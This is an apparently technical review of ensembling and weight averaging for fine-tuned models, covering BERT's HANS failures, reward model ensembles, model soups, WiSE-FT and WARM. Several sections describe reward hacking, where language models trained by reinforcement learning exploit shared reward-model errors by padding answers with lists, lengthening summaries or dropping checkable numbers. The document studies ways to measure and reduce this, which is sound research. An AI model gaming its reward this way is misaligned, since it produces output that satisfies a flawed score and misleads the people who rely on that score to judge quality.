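The hundred BERT models averaged 19% accuracy on HANS sentences with swapped subjects and objects. If each run had a 19% chance of answering each of these sentences correctly, a majority vote of 11 runs would get only about 1% of them right.

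The table also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose instead that half of all pretrained models give each fine-tune a 10% chance of learning the intended rule, and the other half give it a 50% chance. The overall chance is still 30%, but a majority of 11 fine-tunes of the same pretrained model follows the intended rule about 25% of the time, and almost all of these cases come from the second group of pretrained models.

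Correlated errors can make a large panel worth very little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on about 1,000 items. If J judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and unlimited judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independence would predict less than one item in the whole set.

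Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba made errors that were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. The comparison involved only a few models, but it suggests that people combining models should measure how much their errors differ instead of inferring it from the models' names.

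### Reward models with different seeds

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of ensemble comes from research on reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers from a language model. Developers use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning or to choose the best of several answers. Both uses favor answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking.

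Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. Across the 25 models for each size and task, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

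Reward models often disagreed about which answer was best, even when they shared a pretraining seed. When two of the smallest models each chose the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 70% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 45% if they didn't. For the largest models, the figures were 57% and 40%, so sharing a pretraining seed made less difference. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning accounted for a larger share of the variance in larger BERT models.

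The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in both seeds or only in the fine-tuning seed. They used each ensemble to pick the answer with the highest average score from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows how often that answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger T5 reward model.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
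| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed in every row of the table. On summaries, ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed got about 40% of the benefit. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting their standard deviation from the mean, made little difference. One 3-billion-parameter model did about as well on summaries as an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models.

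The larger T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the largest reward models, using as the judge PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on those data. Single models were again significantly worse on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, but not on assistant answers.

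Reinforcement learning gives a language model more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model. With the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty for moving away from the original language model, the larger judge scored the summaries −1.78 after training with a single reward model, −1.31 with a fine-tuning ensemble and −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble. Under a somewhat stronger penalty, all three scores were between about −0.3 and −0.5. Pretraining ensembles therefore reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it.

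### Errors that every member shares

Some mistakes appeared in every member of the pretraining ensembles. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, or with any one of three of its members, the share rose to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original posts. When trained for factual consistency, the language model wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

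Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates can be good near the boundary between good and bad answers but too low far from its training data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u. With J judges,

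Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

The shared part appears in the first formula but not in the second. For example, if every judge overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. We can distinguish the two cases only with outside information about quality.

Reward models can inherit shared errors from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when both were trained on the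 same preference data, and was already present in the pretrained models. Gemma and Llama differ in much more than their seeds, but an ensemble of Gemma fine-tunes would probably keep Gemma's bias toward relationship words.

This matters for methods that treat disagreement as a measure of risk. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models fine-tuned from Gemma-2B on the same data gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about the creators of Superman. The paper proposes penalizing a language model for favoring answers whose scores vary. In a simulation with three possible answers, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting model from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation centers the noise on the true reward, so it includes no errors shared across reward models. All ten reward models also came from one pretrained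 model, so their disagreement doesn't reflect variance from pretraining.

Ensembles that save computation by reusing a pretrained model have the same limitation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two such designs, one that puts several output layers on one shared network and one that trains several low-rank adapters. It cites evidence that adapters protect better against reward hacking.

Combining reward models can still bring modest gains. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on school mathematics problems, using them to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. Using all five instead of one raised the share of problems for which the chosen answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the five alternative ways of combining or choosing reward models was clearly better than a plain average. Only 3% of the language model's answers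 were correct, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Disagreement between models can sometimes be used to estimate their error rate, although it can't detect errors they share. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained with different randomness disagree on about as many in-distribution examples as each gets wrong, so a developer could estimate the error rate without labels. This estimate would be too low for the hundred BERT models, which disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI examples but got about 16% wrong, because fine-tunes of one model share too many mistakes.

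Saxena and colleagues studied how to use agreement out of distribution in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). Their method relies on a pattern that holds for many changes of data source. After a transformation Φ⁻¹ that stretches values near 0% and 100%, models' OOD accuracy lies on a straight line against their in-distribution accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

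If the models are diverse enough, the rate at which pairs of them agree follows a line with the same a and b. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict OOD accuracy.

Saxena and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time to see which makes fine-tuned copies diverse enough. The table shows the average error of the predicted accuracy or F1 score, as a percentage of the true value.

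| New data | Random output layer | Data order | Random 10% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from another inference dataset | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The lines reliably matched only when the copies had different random output layers. Copies that differed in data order agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, so the method would predict too small a fall in accuracy. Dodge and colleagues found that the output layer and the data order contributed about equally to BERT's variation, but they measured validation scores and used a learning rate at least 20 times higher than Saxena and colleagues used for their language models. For the images, Saxena and colleagues trained only an output layer on top of CLIP,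 so data order could affect less of the model. The gap between sources of variation was smaller when they trained the whole network.

Combining fine-tunes of pretrained language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families also reduced the error on the other inference dataset, to between 2% and 3%.

The method would fail on HANS. The hundred BERT models had nearly the same MNLI accuracy, so any line would predict nearly the same HANS score for each, but their actual scores varied widely on cases where lexical overlap doesn't mean entailment. The method gives some warning, because agreement usually doesn't follow a line when accuracy doesn't, as happened with tumor images from a new hospital.

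### Training models to disagree

If ordinary runs all learn the same proxy, their agreement conceals the alternative. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train one network with several output layers, or heads, that must fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from the new source. The main parts of the loss are

L = Σᵢ (error of head i on labelled data) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ)

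where I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, meaning how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Rewarding simple disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could give the opposite of the other's answers while using the same feature. Mutual information is high in that case too, so the penalty pushes the heads toward different features. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

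One test used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled photographs included mismatched pairs. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Method, with two members or heads | Accuracy on the worst combination |
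| --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| Heads trained to disagree, keeping the better head | 82.4% |

Labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble, probably because both members relied on the background, which left no better rule to choose. Training the members to disagree produced an alternative rule, which changing the seed had not done.

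The method needs unlabelled data in which the competing features predict different labels, and it can't guarantee that any head learns the intended rule. On a set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with group labels. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes a similar approach with separate models, and *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) proposes giving more weight to the heads that best fit a few new examples, without retraining.

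### Choosing which examples to label

A single model's uncertainty can also point to examples for which two rules predict different labels. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a model trains on a small labelled set, people label the examples it is least confident about, and the cycle repeats.

In this study, 95% of the bird photographs had backgrounds that matched the bird. The model selected mismatched photographs for labeling far more often than chance, although nothing identified them as mismatched. Its final average accuracy was 11 points higher than with randomly chosen examples, and it needed a fifth as many labels to match the random method's final accuracy. The gains were smaller on other datasets, including 9 points on wildlife photographs and 1 point on Amazon reviews.

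Without pretraining, choosing uncertain examples gave no benefit or did harm. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate birds and backgrounds much more easily using a pretrained model's activations, which may explain why pretrained models detect unusual combinations. *Plex* (2022) found the same advantage for pretraining in larger image models. Pretraining can therefore make the ambiguity easier to resolve even when it doesn't determine which rule a model learns.

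Gleave and Irving found that choosing examples by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random (cited in Eisenstein et al. and in Afrin and Shihab). They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

### Adding examples that separate the rules

When a developer already knows which proxy to worry about, the most direct remedy is to add training examples that contradict it. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, did this for BERT and word overlap. Their best method took a sentence from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped its subject and object, and labelled the pair as non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each version. The table gives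 average accuracy:

| Test | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| HANS, swapped subjects and objects | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| HANS, contrary cases with prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| HANS, contrary cases with passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| HANS, all contrary lexical-overlap cases | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
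| HANS, lexical-overlap cases that fit the heuristic | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| HANS, contrary subsequence cases | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |

A vote among 11 ordinary runs would probably lower accuracy on swapped sentences to about 1%. In contrast, adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, raised it to 100%. Accuracy also rose on prepositional phrases, which the added pairs did not target. This supports the earlier suggestion that BERT had learned much of the necessary grammar, but that the original training data did too little to make it use that grammar. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not improve accuracy.

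Accuracy fell on cases that fit the heuristic, so part of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often. But accuracy averaged over the two kinds of lexical-overlap case rose from 62% to 75%.

Min and colleagues plot the individual runs without giving standard deviations, but the average on swapped sentences limits how much the runs can have varied. The average rounds to 100%, so it is at least 99.5%, and none of the 15 runs can have scored below 92.5%, even if one run made all the mistakes. The hundred runs without added pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The added pairs therefore both corrected the rule and nearly eliminated the effect of the seed on this construction.

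The averages for the other constructions are too far from 100% to show whether the spread narrowed there, and a higher average doesn't guarantee a narrower spread, as the results in *UNMASK* showed. The swapped pairs also helped little with passives. Min and colleagues suspect that pretraining hadn't given BERT a strong enough representation of their grammar.

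## Averaging the weights of several runs

An ensemble of 20 models costs 20 times as much to run as one. Weight averaging avoids this cost by combining the models' parameters instead of their predictions:

θ_avg = (1/M) Σₘ θₘ

Averaging the weights of several runs gives a single model the same size as each of the originals. It is surprising that this ever works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

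### When averaged weights act like an ensemble

Take a model with two weights in sequence, so that its output is vwx, and suppose the correct output is x. The table compares two ways to combine a pair of such models, tested on x = 1:

| First model (v, w) | Second model (v, w) | Average of the two outputs | Output of the averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.99 | 1 |
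| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 0 |

The models in the first row are close together, and the two methods differ by only 0.01. In the second row, both models are perfect, but their weights average to zero, so the averaged model outputs zero.

The first row illustrates a general result: when models have similar weights, averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the models' outputs in an ensemble. Near the average, a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights. The models' deviations from the average sum to zero, so their first-order effects cancel. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) prove that the difference from an ensemble grows with the square of the largest distance between any model and the average. In practice, they found that the models can be further apart than this suggests, as long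 as the loss stays low on the straight lines between them.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, derive an approximation that shows why the loss along the line matters. They call a weight average a soup. For two models mixed in proportions α and 1 − α,

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (−L″ + V)

L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line. It favors the soup when it is positive, as in a valley, and the ensemble when it is negative, as at the top of a loss barrier. V measures how much the two models' outputs differ across the answers to which the soup gives substantial probability. It always favors the ensemble, but it is small if the models are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation predicted the actual differences between the soup and the ensemble well, except for models trained with the highest learning rate, which had moved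 far from their starting point.

### Averaging along one run

The simplest variant needs only one run. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted it to deep networks as stochastic weight averaging:

1. Train the network as usual, for the full schedule or about three quarters of it.
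2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or one that repeatedly falls and then jumps back up.
3. Save the weights after each epoch, or at each low point of the learning rate, and add them to a running average.
4. If the network has layers that rescale activations using statistics from training, recompute those statistics for the averaged weights.

Izmailov and colleagues found that training at these learning rates moves the weights around the edge of a region of good solutions, and that the average of those weights lies closer to the region's center. Averaging weights over ten extra epochs raised the accuracy of one standard ImageNet classifier by 0.8 points, but the researchers measured only in-distribution accuracy.

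Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, tested a denser version of weight averaging. It averages the weights from every training step, starting when validation loss stops improving and ending when the loss has clearly begun to rise. They used five image collections from the DomainBed benchmark, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. A model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the remaining one. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% with ordinary training to 66.9%.

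Averaging the weights of checkpoints from one run might also smooth out the swings in diagnostic scores that Zhou and colleagues saw between neighbouring checkpoints. It can't cancel differences between seeds, because all the checkpoints come from the same seed.

### Averaging many runs

A uniform soup averages every available run, so a few bad runs can spoil it. Wortsman and colleagues therefore prefer a greedy soup:

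1. Sort the fine-tuned models by validation accuracy and start with the best.
2. Try adding the next model to the average.
3. Keep it if validation accuracy does not fall, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen training settings. The greedy soup kept five of these models. The last column shows the average result on five test sets with unusual images, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles.

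| Method | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform soup of all 72 models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup of five models | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted sets, so choosing a model by its ImageNet score is risky. Both soups beat both models on the shifted sets, and they did about as well as the ensemble with a small fraction of the computation at inference. In a larger experiment with a stronger pretrained model, a greedy soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. It scored 85.02% on the shifted sets, compared with 84.38% for the model with the best validation score.

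These runs differed in learning rate, data augmentation and other settings as well as in their seeds. Pairs of models gained more from averaging when fine-tuning had moved them in more different directions, which was easier to achieve by varying the settings. Runs that differ only in the seed would therefore probably gain less. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 such runs, ensembling them made confidence match accuracy better than in a single model, but averaging their weights did not.

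### Averaging with the pretrained model

If the pretrained model can already do the task, it can be part of the average too. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method called WiSE-FT, which mixes the pretrained weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

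θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway mix (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The model halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned models outperformed both of them on both measures. This may be partly because the two models are confident on different images. In experiments that fine-tuned only the output layer, the pretrained model was more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary ImageNet images, so the averaged model tended to match the predictions of whichever model was better suited to the image.

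WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned model's weights with the pretrained weights, should also reduce seed effects. If two runs start from the same pretrained weights, averaging each run equally with those weights halves the distance between the runs and, to a first approximation, cuts the variance of their outputs to a quarter. But the runs agree more because both have moved back toward the pretrained model, including toward any proxy it tends to use.

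### What adding runs can and cannot fix

Ramé and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of M runs into four parts:

error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + locality

- **Bias** is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. Adding runs doesn't change it.
- **Variance** is how much one run's prediction differs from that average. Its contribution shrinks as M grows.
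- **Covariance** is how far two runs deviate in the same direction. Its contribution grows with M toward a fixed limit.
- **Locality** depends on the squared distance between the weights and their average. It is the price of averaging weights instead of predictions.

Suppose that squared bias is 0.04, variance is 0.06, covariance is 0.03 and the runs are close enough to ignore locality:

| Runs averaged | Squared bias | Variance part | Covariance part | Total error |
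| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.0285 | 0.0715 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The first five runs bring most of the benefit. To gain more, a developer has to make the runs less alike, but this usually moves their weights further apart and increases the locality term. When Ramé and colleagues used extreme training settings, or gave each run a different random output layer, the averaged model could perform worse than the individual models.

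The decomposition also predicts which kinds of distribution shift averaging can help with. When the inputs look unfamiliar but the correct rule is the same, runs tend to disagree, and averaging reduces this variance. When a feature's relation to the label changes, runs tend to make the same mistake, which is bias that averaging doesn't remove. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that averaging fails on a set of colored digits where the relation between color and label is reversed between training and test. HANS is closer to the second case, because word overlap usually indicates entailment in MNLI but only half the time in HANS.

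On DomainBed, where unfamiliar inputs are the main difficulty, averaging worked as predicted. In these results, every run began with the same output layer, already trained on the frozen pretrained features:

| Method | Average accuracy on the unseen domain |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 20 runs by validation score | 65.6% |
| Average along one run | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.2% |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 67.6% |
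| Weight average of 60 runs | 68.0% |

Most of the gain was available from a single run, so independent runs added less than the theory might lead one to hope.

These experiments also suggest that averaging reduces the spread of results. Ramé and colleagues repeated them on three splits of the data, with new runs each time. Results varied most on photographs of wild animals, where the standard deviation was 1.8 points for the selected single run and 0.6 for the average of 20. The standard deviation also fell on two of the other four collections and stayed the same on the remaining two. The decomposition predicts such a reduction, but three repetitions are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and the data changed along with the seeds.

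### Why text classifiers gained less

Wortsman and colleagues also made greedy soups from 32 fine-tunes of BERT and of T5 on each of four text tasks. For BERT, the gains over the best single model were 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.5 points. The 0.7-point gain is only two more correct answers out of 277. T5 gained more on three of the four tasks, but never by much.

The image and text results differ partly because of what was measured. CLIP's greedy soup gained only 0.7 points on ImageNet itself and more on out-of-distribution data, which the text experiments did not include.

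Juneja and colleagues suggest another reason: an average of text classifiers can land on a loss barrier. This could happen often with the hundred BERT models, which fell into clusters of 88 and 12. A developer who averaged five of them at random would have a 48% chance of including models from both clusters.

They also measured HANS performance along the lines between models, using the five best and five worst models on the contrary lexical-overlap cases. Between a good model and a bad one, MNLI accuracy fell where the line crossed the barrier. Between two bad models, HANS loss was much lower away from the endpoints, so their region of weight space contains better models than the ones training produced. Between two good models, HANS loss improved only slightly, although MNLI loss improved more than it did between bad ones.

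The lower loss did not consistently bring higher accuracy. Loss depends on how much probability a model gives the correct answer, while accuracy depends only on which answer gets the most. If averaging raises the correct answer's probability from 1% to 40%, the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 0.9, but with two possible answers the model is still wrong. Averaging two models that rely on word overlap may therefore produce a model that still relies on it but is less confident in the resulting predictions.

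Training the output layer first removes most of the barriers, which should make fine-tuned BERT models easier to average. But Juneja and colleagues point out that it also makes the models more alike, so there is less to gain from combining them.

### Reward models and newer language models

Weight averaging is useful in AI safety because a single averaged reward model can replace an ensemble of reward models and takes less compute to run. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model, varying the data order and training settings, and averaged their weights. They then used the averaged model to train a language model to write summaries. Its summaries beat those of a model trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the study's stand-in for human preferences.

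Averaging also delayed reward hacking. As training continued, a separate control reward first rose and then collapsed, and the collapse came later when the average included more reward models (two, six or ten). The paper attributes part of the benefit to the way averaging handles mislabelled preference data. Each run memorizes wrong labels differently, so averaging the weights weakens what the runs memorized and keeps what they have in common. Averaging their predictions instead retained the memorized labels.

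However, the runs can have a proxy in common. If the people who labelled the data tended to prefer longer answers, every run could learn to reward length. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors even in reward models that were pretrained separately, and an average of fine-tunes from one pretrained model should be at least as prone to them.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used WiSE-FT to mix the weights of early and later checkpoints from fine-tuning on general reasoning problems. The early checkpoints gave more varied answers, and the later ones were more accurate on a single attempt. The mixed model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from a mixed model also reached higher single-attempt accuracy with less data. This is evidence that averaging can preserve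 useful variety within a model, but not that it reduces variation between seeds.

Low-rank adapters need some care. An adapter's correction to the weights is a product, BA, and averaging the A matrices and B matrices separately does not give the average of the corrections. For two adapters it gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine half of one adapter with half of the other, and neither run trained those combinations. The resulting average can be useless, as it was for the two perfect models that averaged to zero. A developer can avoid the problem by multiplying out each correction before averaging.

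The most useful experiment on seed effects would be to fine-tune a language model with many different seeds, average the weights within separate groups of runs, and compare the spread of scores among the averaged models with the spread among single runs on a diagnostic set or a safety test.

### A harder test for strongly pretrained models

The early successes of WiSE-FT and soups came from fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has more than a million images. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built a harder benchmark, ImageNet-RIB. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant and averaged the changes.

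The table shows results for one architecture with four kinds of pretraining. The soup here combines the pretrained model with three models fine-tuned by different methods, so the results don't show the effect of averaging over seeds.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Output layer only | WiSE-FT | Soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 41.8% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
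| ImageNet-21K | 56.6% | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 | −16.0 |
| LAION-2B | 60.4% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 | −17.9 |

The models with the most pretraining data started out best but lost by far the most. After ordinary fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged about 22%, compared with 43% for the model pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. Averaging the weights of several runs recovered about half of the loss, while training only the output layer avoided nearly all of it.

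WiSE-FT lost 21.6 points with the LAION-2B model, while choosing at random between the pretrained and fine-tuned models for each image would lose about 19 on average. With ImageNet-1K pretraining, WiSE-FT did much better than random choice. This suggests that fine-tuning had moved the LAION-2B model too far for averaging to work well. Hwang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method that updated the whole network, so gentler fine-tuning might have done less damage. Even so, more pretraining data doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned weights stay close enough to the pretrained ones for averaging to work well.

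### What the average inherits

When averaging works, it makes the outcome depend less on the fine-tuning seed and more on the pretrained model. The two-feature model is linear, so averaging its weights is the same as averaging its predictions. With a pretrained difference of 0.05 in favor of the first feature and fine-tuning noise of 0.1, 31% of single runs rely more on the second feature, compared with about 5% of averages of 11 runs. This is an improvement if the first feature is the intended one, but if the second is, averaging removes most of the chance of learning the right rule by luck.

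In the decomposition, a given pretrained model's preferences are part of the bias, which averaging its fine-tunes can't remove.

Averaging the weights of models from separate pretraining runs would cancel some of these preferences if it worked, but it usually fails. Wortsman and colleagues note in the WiSE-FT paper that mixing the weights of two networks trained from different random starts gives a network no better than an untrained one. One reason is that a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose one model's first unit reads x₁ and adds it to the output, while its second unit reads x₂ and subtracts it. A second model has the same two units in the opposite order. Both models compute x₁ − x₂, but in their average each unit reads a mixture of the inputs and has an output weight of zero, so the averaged model always outputs zero.

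Researchers can sometimes reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging the weights. This would not have helped with the BERT clusters, since Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within each attention head and found that the original order was already the best match. For separately pretrained models, a developer can still average the models' predictions, which requires running every model, or train one model to copy another's representation, as Yang and Park did.
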